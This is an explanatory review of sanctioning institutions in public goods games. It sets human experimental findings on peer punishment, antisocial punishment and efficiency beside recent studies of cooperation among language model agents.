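# Which Sanctioning Institutions Keep Populations of Language Model Agents Cooperative

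## The cooperation problem and the kinds of sanction

A sanctioning institution is a group or a set of rules that lets members, or an enforcer acting for them, punish or reward other members' actions. People build such institutions where everyone gains if all contribute but each person gains more by holding back. Everyday examples from *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) are international climate agreements and sales platforms where traders rate each other.

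The same problem can arise among language model agents. In these programs, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, reads a description of its situation and chooses what to do, usually many times in a row. One firm's buying agent may deal with another firm's selling agent, and *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) points out that no single party then controls both. Anyone who sets the rules for such a population can draw on forty years of experiments on people but only a few years of experiments on agents.

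### The public goods game

Most of the evidence comes from one game. Each of n members receives an endowment of e tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number m and divides the result equally among all members, whatever they paid in. A member i who contributes c<sub>i</sub> tokens earns the tokens kept plus an equal share of the multiplied pot:

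$$\text{payoff}_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{m \times (\text{sum of all contributions})}{n}$$

Each token a member puts in the pot makes the group richer because the multiplier m is above 1, but it returns less than one token to that member because m is below n. That return, m/n, is the marginal per capita return.

A 2006 experiment, which Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated in seven European laboratories, gave 12 members 20 tokens each and multiplied their contributions by 1.6. When everyone is in one group, the marginal per capita return is 1.6/12, or about 0.13. If all 12 contribute everything, the pot of 240 tokens grows to 384 and each member earns 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

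If one member keeps all 20 tokens while the other eleven contribute all of theirs, the pot holds 220 tokens, grows to 352 and pays 29.3 to everyone. The free rider, a member who contributes little or nothing and still takes a share, ends up with 49.3 tokens, 17.3 more than under full cooperation. The other eleven lose 2.7 tokens each, and the group is 12 tokens poorer. Whatever the others do, a token is worth 1 to its owner if kept and 0.13 if contributed, so members who care only about their own tokens all keep them and finish with 20 each instead of 32.

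### What it takes to deter a free rider, and who pays

The sanctioning version of this game adds a further stage, in which each member sees what the others contributed and receives another 20 tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent on punishment removes three tokens from its target, and each token spent on reward adds one.

Removing the free rider's gain of 17.3 tokens takes six punishment tokens, because six destroy 18 tokens and five destroy only 15. The free rider is then left with 31.3 tokens, slightly less than the 32 they would have had by contributing. A member who expects this punishment and wants more tokens therefore contributes. The gain from free riding on full contributors is e × (1 − m/n), so it falls as the group gets smaller, though slowly at first. In a group of seven, the size used in one of the main experiments on agents, the gain is 15.4 tokens and deterrence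 still takes six punishment tokens.

The punishment's six-token cost is small when split among eleven members. If it works and the free rider contributes fully from the next round on, each of the other eleven earns 2.7 more tokens per round. But a member who pays all six tokens alone needs three rounds to earn them back, while the ten who paid nothing are better off from the next round. If six members pay one token each, they are 1.7 tokens ahead after the next round and the five who paid nothing are 2.7 ahead, so every member wants the punishment to happen but would rather someone else paid for it.

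This is the second-order problem, and a member who contributes to the pot but leaves others to pay for punishment is a second-order free rider. In the example, a member who knew that the others would spend exactly five punishment tokens would add the sixth, because the five would be wasted without it. But the eleven members decide at the same time, so they can easily spend only two tokens, which deter nobody, or eleven, which is five more than needed.

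Enforcement is thus itself a public good, as *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2014) explains, and members can free ride on it. Punishing these second-order free riders also takes tokens, so members can leave that to others too. The paper also points out that once everyone contributes, nobody has occasion to punish, so members who would punish look the same and earn the same as members who would not. The punishers can then dwindle by chance, unnoticed, until a new free rider goes unpunished.

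When members pay for enforcement in advance, those who don't contribute can be identified because they haven't paid into the fund. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) makes this point with a mathematical model of an evolving population. In that model, the fund still runs out unless the enforcer also punishes those who fail to pay into it.

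### The kinds of institution

The choices open to a designer fall into seven families.

- Under *peer punishment*, members pay from their own earnings to reduce the earnings of another member.
- With *reward*, they pay to raise the earnings of a member, usually one who contributed.
- *Pool punishment* has members pay in advance for an enforcer that then fines offenders, much as taxpayers fund a police force.
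- *Exclusion* shuts a free rider out of the group or out of its benefits.
- A *reputation* system shows members how a partner treated earlier partners, so that they can refuse to cooperate with someone who has a bad record.
- A *contract* commits members to payments among themselves that depend on what each one does, while a *mediator* is a third party, with a plan known to all, that acts for every member who delegates the choice to it.
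- *Prevention* makes the harmful act impossible, for instance through software that refuses the action before it takes effect.

The comparison with the police comes from *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014). The accounts of reputation, contracts and mediators follow *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares such mechanisms among language model agents.

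Fines, rewards and bad reputations work only on agents that respond to pressure. Deterrence, which punishes a harmful act after it is done, therefore depends on an agent's dispositions. Prevention does not, because it limits what the agent is able to do, but it has a narrow range of uses. In a public goods game, it would mean a rule that refuses any contribution below some minimum, which would leave no dilemma to study. Outside the laboratory, it requires a program that can recognise the harmful act in advance. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who designed the blocking rules they test, acknowledge that such rules cannot judge whether a message misleads its reader.

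*The Hard Problem of Cooperation* follows the political economist Elinor Ostrom in using "institution" to mean an option to punish together with shared rules about when to use it. Most experimenters use the word more loosely and count the option alone. But members can have the option without agreeing on what deserves punishment, so an experiment that supplies only the option tests both its effect and whether the members share rules for using it.

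### What counts as success

Contributions can be a misleading measure of how well a group is doing, because a group that punishes a lot can contribute more than one that punishes little and still end up poorer. Each punishment token takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, so the group loses four. A one-for-one reward moves a token from one member to another and leaves the group's total unchanged.

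To catch this, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, use normalized efficiency, which places a group's earnings after all sanctions on a scale from universal free riding (0) to full cooperation (1):

$$\text{normalized efficiency} = \frac{\text{group earnings} - \text{earnings if nobody contributes}}{\text{earnings if all contribute fully} - \text{earnings if nobody contributes}}$$

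Heavy punishment can push the figure below 0, and rewards that give more than they cost can push it above 1. The table below shows one round for the group of twelve. The earnings leave out the 20 extra tokens each member receives for sanctions, which would add the same amount to every row.

| What the twelve members do | Average contribution | Group earnings after sanctions | Normalized efficiency |
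|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 0 | 240 | 0 |
| All contribute 10, no punishment | 10 | 312 | 0.50 |
| All contribute 15, twelve punishment tokens | 15 | 300 | 0.42 |
| Eleven contribute 20, one nothing, no punishment | 18.3 | 372 | 0.92 |
| The same, six punishment tokens | 18.3 | 348 | 0.75 |
| All contribute 20 | 20 | 384 | 1 |

Between the second row and the third, contributions rise by half, but the group loses 12 tokens. Nine punishment tokens would have been enough to cancel the whole benefit of the higher contributions. With a lone free rider, the group loses 12 tokens to free riding in that round and another 24 to punishing it. It breaks even only if the punishment leads to two further rounds of full contribution that would not otherwise have happened, which is impossible in a single-round game.

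Among human players, the option to punish can raise contributions while lowering efficiency. In the first wave of online games that Alsobay and colleagues ran, it raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment, but normalized efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave, contributions rose by about as much and efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

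Average contributions over all rounds do not show whether cooperation is stable. Without sanctions, people typically start by contributing about half of their endowment, then contribute less as the rounds go on. Language model agents need not follow this pattern. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran groups of four agents for ten rounds with one family of models, Qwen 2.5, and found that contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size.

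Populations with nearly the same average contribution can behave very differently, which matters to anyone who depends on the pot being full every day. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports average contributions for agents running on two older OpenAI models, 9.24 tokens for o1-preview and 9.28 for o3-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. The o3-mini agents stayed close to a fixed amount. The o1-preview agents swung between extremes, with 44% of their contributions at 15 tokens or more and 51% at 5 or fewer, the paper's threshold for counting an agent as a free rider. The o1-preview figures come from a single run (one complete play of the game by one group), so they illustrate the pattern but do not establish how that model usually behaves.

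### How a language model agent plays

The experiment of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues illustrates the procedure. Seven agents play for 15 rounds, with the endowment, multiplier and sanction prices described above. In every round, a program sends each agent a written prompt to choose between the group with sanctions and the group without, then another to decide how much to contribute. The program then sends agents in the group with sanctions a list of the others' contributions and prompts them to assign punishment and reward tokens.

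Each prompt contains the rules, including the payoff formula in words, and the agent's total earnings so far. It also contains a record of the last five rounds, with the agent's own choices and stated reasons and the other agents' choices and earnings. The other agents are identified by numbers that the program shuffles every round, so an agent cannot track a particular individual or easily take revenge on one. The agents exchange no messages. Each replies in a fixed format, with a short justification followed by a choice or a number. The program reads the answers, calculates everyone's payoff, adds the results to the record and starts the next round.

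An experimenter makes several decisions that do not arise in a laboratory with people, and the most consequential may be what to tell the agents about their goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the agents no goal, and several of the older models they test contribute most of their tokens. Tewolde and colleagues tell each agent to maximize its own points, and the recent models they test almost always refuse to cooperate when a game is played once with no mechanism in place. The instruction may not explain the whole difference, because the models also differ and only the first game is repeated.

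### Why human findings may not transfer

Transfer is the claim that a finding about human groups also holds for groups of language model agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues give three reasons to doubt it: a fine does not frighten an agent, the agent may not remember the fine, and its behaviour comes from its instructions rather than from any stake in the outcome.

The lack of fear seems the weakest of these objections, at least on its own, because the deterrence argument above requires only an agent that prefers 32 tokens to 31.3 and expects the six punishment tokens to arrive. An agent told to maximize its points has that preference for the purposes of the game, and Tewolde and colleagues find that their agents mostly cite self-interest in their written reasoning, even when they cooperate. But if the prompt sets no goal, the agent may not act to avoid losing tokens, so whether a fine deters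 it could depend on one line of the instructions.

A more practical worry is that agents can lose their record of a sanction. A person who paid a painful fine in round 3 will probably still remember it in round 9. An agent with a five-round record will not, because by then the program has dropped round 3 from the prompt. All that remains is a slightly lower total, with nothing to show that a fine caused it. Designers can lengthen the record, so this is a limit of particular set-ups and not of agents in general, but it means that the same institution can work differently depending on how many rounds the agents' record covers.

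Finally, the models' training text probably includes descriptions of public goods experiments and their typical results, so an agent may reproduce a familiar result without responding to the game's incentives. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) with published human data. Eight of the eleven models matched human contributions in the first round, and none did in the tenth. A model that had memorised how such games open would produce that pattern, and so would one that tends to split amounts in half. Either way, a match with human contributions in the first round gives little reason to expect that agents will react like people when somebody fines them.

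## What peer punishment does to contributions and earnings in human groups

People usually contribute more to a common pot when they can punish one another, but they do not reliably earn more. In one of the largest experiments so far, they earned less on average. A designer considering peer punishment therefore needs to know when the extra contributions outweigh its cost.

### Contributions with and without punishment

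Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied groups that share a resource such as a fishery, where each member gains by taking more and everyone loses if all of them do. They compared groups that could only talk, groups that could only sanction one another, and groups that talked once and could then sanction repeatedly. The same people stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and could build reputations. Members who punished someone for taking too much could therefore benefit in later rounds if that person took less.

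Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people would punish without that prospect. They put 112 students into groups of four for a public goods game with 20 tokens each and a marginal per capita return of 0.4. Every student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the order varied. Some students stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new random group every round. The computer hid players' identities, so nobody could recognise a particular free rider later.

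In this game each member earns 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and a lone free rider earns 44. Each punishment point takes away 10% of the target's earnings for the round and costs the punisher one token, or more from the third point on. Three points cut the free rider's earnings to 30.8 tokens, less than the 32 from contributing. The other three members can assign these points by spending one token each, and each earns 8 tokens more in the next round if the free rider then contributes everything. If the group changes every round, that gain usually goes to other players instead of the punishers.

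Self-interested players should ignore the option to punish, even in a fixed group. Everyone knows that the tenth round is the last, so nobody has a reason to pay to punish then. The threat of punishment is therefore empty, so nobody contributes. The same reasoning applies to the ninth round, and so on back to the first.

The students behaved very differently, as their average contributions (out of 20 tokens) show:

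| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, contributions fell until 75% of the students in changing groups and 53% of those in fixed groups gave nothing in the last round. With punishment, 82.5% of the students in fixed groups gave everything in the last round, though two of the ten fixed groups still finished with average contributions of only 13.5 and 10.5 tokens.

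Students in the changing groups almost never faced the same three people two rounds in a row, but each session had only 24 students, so over ten rounds everyone met some of the others again without knowing it. To rule out these repeat meetings, Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which no two people met more than once under the same rules. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary changing groups, and people still punished in the last round, when it could not benefit them.

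Much of the effect came from the threat of punishment. When students who had played ten rounds without punishment gained the option, their contributions rose at once, before anyone could have learned from being fined. Contributions fell just as quickly when the option was removed. Actual punishment also worked, because students assigned more punishment points to those whose contributions fell further below the average of the others. In fixed groups, 89% of those punished after giving less than their full endowment gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. In changing groups, the figures were 78% and 3.8 tokens.

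Fehr and Gächter think people punish strangers because free riding makes them angry. They asked 33 people who had not played to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 francs. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average anger was 5.7 when the others had contributed about 16 francs each and 3.8 when they had contributed about 5. The survey suggests that free riding provokes anger but does not show that anger caused the punishment in the experiment. If it did, human groups had members who would punish without being paid to, and a designer cannot assume the same of agents whose only instruction is to maximize their own points.

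### Why higher contributions need not bring higher earnings

In the first round, both fixed and changing groups earned roughly 40% less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round, and changing groups from the ninth. By the tenth round, the gain was roughly 20% in fixed groups and 10% in changing ones. Students punished most in the early rounds, while they were still establishing that free riding would be expensive, and earnings without punishment fell over time as contributions decayed.

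By the payoff formula, the higher contributions in the last round would alone have raised earnings by about 41% in fixed groups and 30% in changing groups. The actual gains were smaller because punishment still removed about half of this benefit in fixed groups and two thirds in changing groups.

For any public goods game, it is possible to work out how much a punishment token must achieve to justify itself. Let m be the multiplier on the pot and k the number of tokens that one punishment token removes from its target. Each extra token contributed makes the group m − 1 tokens richer, and each punishment token makes it 1 + k tokens poorer. The group gains from punishment only if

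$$\frac{\text{extra tokens contributed}}{\text{punishment tokens spent}} > \frac{1 + k}{m - 1}$$

With the multiplier of 1.6 and the three-to-one punishment from the previous section, the right-hand side is 4/0.6, or about 6.7. Each punishment token therefore has to raise contributions by nearly seven tokens in total over all the rounds it affects. With a multiplier of 3, an increase of two tokens would be enough.

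In many experiments, punishment has not raised average earnings. In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues listed four earlier experiments in which punishment lowered average earnings, three in which it made no significant difference and one in which it raised them. The four that found lower earnings include the experiment by Ostrom and colleagues and a second experiment by Fehr and Gächter, published in 2002, which again found that punishment promotes cooperation among people who do not meet repeatedly.

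Dreber and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 104 people, who played in pairs. After each round, the same pair played another with probability 0.75. Players could cooperate, which cost 1 unit and gave the other player 2, or defect, which took 1 unit from the other player. In some sessions, players could also punish, which cost 1 unit and removed 4 from the other player. A second version of the game raised the benefit of cooperation from 2 units to 3.

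The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% of decisions to 52% in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second. Average earnings did not change significantly in either version, because the losses from punishment roughly offset the gains from extra cooperation. In the first version, an act of cooperation adds 1 unit to the pair's total, a defection adds nothing and a punishment destroys 5. For every 100 decisions, the extra cooperation added about 31 units and the punishments destroyed 38. In the second version, the extra cooperation added about 33 units and the punishments destroyed 29.

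The people who punished most tended to earn least, and in the first version of the experiment the five highest earners never punished. When a partner defected, high earners usually defected in return, while low earners were more likely to pay to punish. This does not prove that punishing lowered people's earnings, since they chose whether to punish, but Dreber and colleagues ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that the punishers had met more defectors.

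*Winners Don't Punish* weakens the case for punishment in larger groups less than its title suggests. In a pair, a player can respond to a defector by ceasing to cooperate, which costs little and hurts only the defector. In a group of four or twelve, a member who stops contributing hurts everyone who still contributes. Fehr and Gächter note that in their own game, without punishment, people who dislike free riders can only stop contributing themselves. *Winners Don't Punish* is therefore a better guide to dealings between a buying agent and a selling agent than to a population that shares one pot.

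Another objection is that the games were too short. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested this in 2008 with 207 people in groups of three. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reported that earlier experiments had lasted no more than ten rounds, and that in a longer game both groups and individuals ended up better off with punishment. The long game had 50 rounds. In the experiment by Dreber and colleagues, people played 79 rounds on average but changed partners about every three rounds, so they had to establish the threat of punishment anew each time. How long the same members stay together seems to matter more than the total number of rounds, because early punishment lowers earnings and only later rounds can make up the loss.

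The only gain in the 2008 review came from an experiment by Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann, who varied how much damage a punishment token does. Dreber and colleagues chose a four-to-one ratio because that experiment had found it more effective at promoting cooperation than other ratios. If a punishment is too weak to make free riding unprofitable, the group pays for it and gets little in return. But a stronger punishment destroys more earnings each time somebody uses it. In the formula above, with a multiplier of 1.6, raising k from 3 to 4 raises the required contributions from 6.7 tokens to 8.3. The higher ratio increases the group's earnings only if it deters enough free riding for members to punish less often.

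### One experiment with 360 versions of the game

The experiments differed in length, group size, punishment price and much else, so nobody could tell which difference explained the conflicting results. In a 2011 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies, Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange combined many earlier experiments and found that punishment increases cooperation. Pooling the experiments does not solve the problem, because, as Alsobay and colleagues point out, studies in a meta-analysis also differ in ways that nobody recorded, and journals may never have published the experiments that found no effect.

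Alsobay and colleagues instead varied 14 features of the game at once, using the same software and recruitment for nearly everyone. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds. The marginal per capita return ranged from 0.06 to 0.7. Other features included whether members could chat, reward one another, or see what others earned.

Each experiment paired two games that were identical except that members could punish in only one. The difference in earnings between the two estimates the effect of punishment in that setting. A single pair gives a noisy estimate because one unusually generous group can change it a lot. In the first wave, the researchers accepted this noise to cover as many settings as possible, running almost every setting once, with 3,618 people in 335 games. In the second, they drew 20 new settings at random, registered them in advance and ran each version 8 to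 12 times, with 3,482 people in 417 games. They used the first wave to find patterns and the second to check that those patterns held in new settings.

On average, punishment raised contributions and lowered normalized efficiency, as the previous section reported, but its effects varied widely between settings. For the first wave, the researchers sorted similar settings into 20 clusters. Punishment raised efficiency from 0.56 to 0.80 in the best cluster, a gain of 43%, and lowered it from 0.78 to 0.44 in the worst, a loss of 44%. The estimated effect on efficiency was negative in 15 of the 20 clusters. In the second wave, the effects ranged from a gain of 29% to a loss of 44%.

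These extremes probably overstate how much the true effects vary, because the largest and smallest of 20 noisy estimates are likely to be the ones most distorted by chance. The 44% loss in the first wave comes from only 13 games and is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the evidence for the 43% gain is stronger. In the second wave, Alsobay and colleagues attribute about 37% of the variation between settings to real differences and the rest to sampling error. Those real differences are still large enough that the average effect poorly predicts the effect in any one setting.

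To find out which features matter, the researchers trained several statistical models on the first wave. Each model used a setting's features and the earnings of groups that could not punish to predict the earnings of groups that could. The best model explained 53% of the variation in the second wave, relative to a forecast that always used the first-wave average. The pooled forecasts of 53 academics explained 2%, and those of 500 laypeople 5%. None of the 553 people beat the model, although the best layperson came very close. With only 20 settings to predict, the model's lead over the pooled academics fell just short of statistical significance.

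The researchers then shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the second-wave settings and measured how much the model's error grew. A large increase means the model relied on that feature.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error when shuffled | How it changes the effect of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Members can chat | 60% | Better |
| Tokens start in the pot or with the member | 18% | Depends on the next feature |
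| Members can give any amount, or only all or nothing | Between 11.5% and 18% | Depends on where tokens start |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds help only if members can chat |
| Members can see what others earn | Between 4.6% and 11.5% | Depends on other features, and weakens the benefit of longer games with chat |
| Members can reward one another | 4.6% | Better |
| Marginal per capita return | Very small | Higher returns help slightly |
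| Cost and damage of punishment | About zero | No clear effect |

Chat was the most important feature in all five models the researchers tried. The journal version, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026), reports that chat was roughly three times as important as any other feature. The experiment does not show why chat helps, but a plausible reason is that members can agree on what deserves punishment and who will deliver it, so that they spend enough tokens to deter people but no more than they need.

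Chat can also help members exploit a badly designed rule. In one game with rewards, 15 players organised a ring over chat and spent all their coins on rewarding one another in every round. They earned far more than if they had all contributed fully to the pot, and Alsobay and colleagues excluded the game as an outlier. A designer who adds rewards that are worth more than they cost should expect capable members to find the same loophole.

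The interaction between chat and length is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiments. The fixed groups of Fehr and Gächter could not talk, yet punishment became more profitable for them as the rounds went on. One possible explanation is that their groups contributed only 37% of the endowment without punishment, and less as time passed, so the threat of punishment could raise contributions a lot. The online groups contributed 73% without punishment, so there was less free riding to prevent, and punishment could easily cost more than it saved.

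The default allocation of tokens also affects how well punishment works, although few researchers had studied this. In some games, the tokens started in members' private accounts and members chose how many to contribute. In others, the tokens started in the pot and members chose how many to withdraw. The possible payoffs were the same. Starting in the pot made punishment more effective when members could withdraw any amount, but less effective when they had to leave or take everything. Alsobay and colleagues call the second result surprising and do not explain it, so it seems unwise to rely on it much.

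The near-zero importance of the cost and damage of punishment can be consistent with Nikiforakis and Normann, despite the apparent contradiction. If a stronger punishment deters more free riding but also destroys more each time, contributions can rise with the ratio of damage to cost while earnings stay about the same. The model may also have fit noise in the first-wave data and missed a real effect, as Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is a reason to look at communication before fine-tuning the price of a punishment token, but a self-interested member still has no reason to stop free riding if punishment is too weak to make it unprofitable.

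### Punishment outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that people rarely accept a personal loss to punish one another outside the laboratory. If he is right, experiments show how people use punishment when an experimenter makes it available, but not that punishment keeps real communities cooperative.

The real cases that Fehr and Gächter mention do not settle the matter. During the 1979 oil crisis, American motorists got into fistfights with people who pushed into petrol queues, and somebody shot one man dead. This was costly punishment, but not an example of an efficient institution. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities expelled strike breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. This can require very little of each member, and it is closer to exclusion than to paying to destroy another person's earnings.

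Guala's doubt matters more for explaining human cooperation than for designing an artificial population, because a designer can give agents the option to punish. But it weakens one argument for doing so, which is that peer punishment must be a good arrangement because human societies already rely on it.

### When to expect punishment to pay for itself

Experimenters should first measure how well the population does without punishment, since that limits what punishment can add. In the group of twelve from the previous section, full cooperation is worth 144 tokens more per round than universal free riding. If the group's normalized efficiency is 0.9 without punishment, perfect cooperation would add only 14.4 tokens per round, and four punishment tokens would destroy more than that. At an efficiency of 0.4, there are 86.4 tokens to gain, so the group could spend up to 21 punishment tokens per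 round and still benefit, if the punishment produced full cooperation.

The number of rounds that the same members will spend together also matters. A population that re-forms for every task goes through the early losses of establishing the threat of punishment each time, and Fehr and Gächter's changing groups needed nearly all of their ten rounds to earn more than they would have without punishment. In a lasting population, those losses are tolerable if punishment becomes rare once members expect it. If members still punish as often in later rounds as in the first few, a designer has little reason to expect a delayed gain.

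Members should also be able to talk to each other, and the evidence for this is stronger than for any other condition. But talking helps groups cooperate even when they cannot punish, so a fair test compares a population that can only talk with one that can also punish. If talk alone brings a population close to full cooperation, adding punishment is likely to lower its earnings.

All of this assumes that punishment falls mainly on free riders. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that people in some places also punished high contributors, sometimes enough to cancel the rise in cooperation.

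Even where all these conditions hold, a forecast from human games is only a starting point. Abdullah Almaatouq, a researcher on the 360-condition experiment, warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that the gap between such games and real settings is large, and advises policymakers to experiment in the setting they care about. For a designer, the smallest useful experiment compares earnings after punishment in the same population with and without the option to punish. Each run lasts as many rounds as the members will actually spend together, and the pair of runs is repeated several times.

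## Punishment of cooperators and retaliation in human groups

Antisocial punishment is punishment of a member who contributed as much as the punisher or more, and it occurs in many human groups. Where the rules allow it, targets also punish whoever punished them, which is called counter-punishment.

### Antisocial punishment in sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues ran the same public goods game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The endowment of 20 tokens and the return of 0.4 per token were the same as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, but each punishment token removed three tokens from its target. Students saw what the others had contributed but never learned who had punished them.

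The cities differed only slightly in how harshly students punished free riders, but much more in how harshly they punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This antisocial punishment was rare in some cities, while in others it was as harsh as the punishment of free riders. The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment, with average contributions out of 20 tokens.

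| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
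| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Punishment raised contributions by more than five tokens in all eight cities with the least antisocial punishment, but in only one of the other eight, Seoul. It made no statistically significant difference in five cities. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions when punishment was available (rank correlation −0.90).

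Cities differ in many ways, so comparing groups within the same city gives better evidence that antisocial punishment itself does harm. Among groups in the same city that started with the same contributions, an extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower in later rounds, while an extra point of punishment for free riding was associated with contributions about 0.5 tokens higher. Antisocial punishment doesn't account for all of the low cooperation, because cities that later punished cooperators heavily already contributed less in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been punished.

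Herrmann and colleagues also compared the students' behaviour with two national scores, one for how strongly survey respondents condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and one for confidence in the police, the courts and contracts. Antisocial punishment was harsher where either score was low. The 16 groups of students came from only 15 countries, so many other national differences could produce the same correlation. The economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China had little antisocial punishment despite scoring poorly on democratic measures.

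### What later analyses dispute

The term "antisocial" covers more than hostility to generous people. A student who contributes nothing and punishes another who did the same also counts as an antisocial punisher, because the target gave as much as the punisher. Andrews (2025), in *Who punishes?*, therefore reanalysed the data by the target's absolute contribution. People who contributed more did not receive significantly more punishment in any city. Each extra token contributed generally reduced punishment by between 0.05 and 0.10 tokens, though contributions made no significant difference in Riyadh and Muscat.

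Free riders were thus still the most likely to be punished in most cities, even where many cooperators were punished too. Andrews presents this as adding to the original findings, not refuting them. An earlier reanalysis by Fu and Putterman counted punishment of anyone who contributed more than the group's average and got similar results to the original, so the harm from punishing cooperators does not depend on exactly how such punishment is defined.

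*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) more directly questions whether punishment works by deterring free riders. In the same data, most of the increase in contributions came from people who never punished or who punished only free riders, and much of it came in the first round, before anyone had been fined. This fits the idea that the threat of punishment reassures willing contributors that others will contribute too. But the researchers sorted people by how they behaved once punishment was available, so a free rider who started contributing because of the threat could be counted as a cooperator, which would hide the deterrence.

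### Why people punish cooperators

Free riders may want revenge on high contributors, who are the most likely to have punished them. Herrmann and colleagues found that, in data pooled across cities, students who received more punishment in one round gave more antisocial punishment in the next. When cities were analyzed separately, according to *Punishment Strategies across Societies*, this link was statistically significant in only two of the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, Samara and Seoul, but in five cities with little of it. People evidently do take revenge, but this does not explain why antisocial punishment is more common in Athens than in Boston.

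The same paper reports a new experiment with 192 students in Haifa. Some stayed in one group, while others never met the same person twice and so could not take revenge on a particular punisher. Both sets spent similar amounts on punishing cooperators, and being punished did not predict antisocial punishment in the next round in either set. The experiment had only five sessions of strangers, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

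Participants cannot take revenge in single-round games. In *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021) describe earlier single-round games in which Russian participants punished cooperators and Swiss participants hardly did. Their own single-round games in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey found only small differences in antisocial punishment. Americans and Britons contributed more than Moroccans and Turks, mainly because they expected others to contribute more. The larger gaps between cities in the ten-round games may therefore reflect how groups develop over time as well as participants' initial preferences.

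Another possibility is that people dislike anyone who departs from the usual contribution, including those who exceed it. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* classified the students by whom they punished. In Athens, 55% punished people both above and below their own contribution, compared with 10% in Boston. Subtracting the other categories leaves 24% in Athens and 4% in Boston who punished only people at or above their own level. In Haifa, students punished more heavily the further a contribution was from their own in either direction, as people enforcing a moderate norm would.

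There is also evidence against this explanation: in most of the 16 cities, antisocial punishment became lighter as the target's contribution rose, whereas a dislike of generosity should make it heavier. Some of these punishers may have been pressing middling contributors to give more. The classification is also loose, because anyone who punishes often over ten rounds is likely to punish both people who gave more than they did and people who gave less, whatever the motive.

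Rivalry is a third possible explanation. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue that people often punish to improve their position relative to the target. Their strongest evidence is that antisocial punishment is extremely rare in experiments where each token spent on punishment removes only one token from the target, so punishing cannot change the gap between the two players.

However, rivalry explains antisocial punishment only if people want to extend a lead as well as catch up with richer members. High contributors already earn less from the game than low contributors in the same group, so someone who only wanted to catch up would punish free riders. Punishment also does little to extend a lead in a group of four. A punisher who spends one token to take three from the target lowers the average earnings of the other three members by one token, and so gains relative to the target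 but not relative to that average.

Some antisocial punishment may be error by students who misread the screen or tried out the option. Random punishment would fall equally on high and low contributors, and punishment in Riyadh and Muscat roughly did. But error alone does not explain why antisocial punishment nearly disappears at a one-to-one price. It also does not explain the link with civic norms, unless students in some countries understood the game less well.

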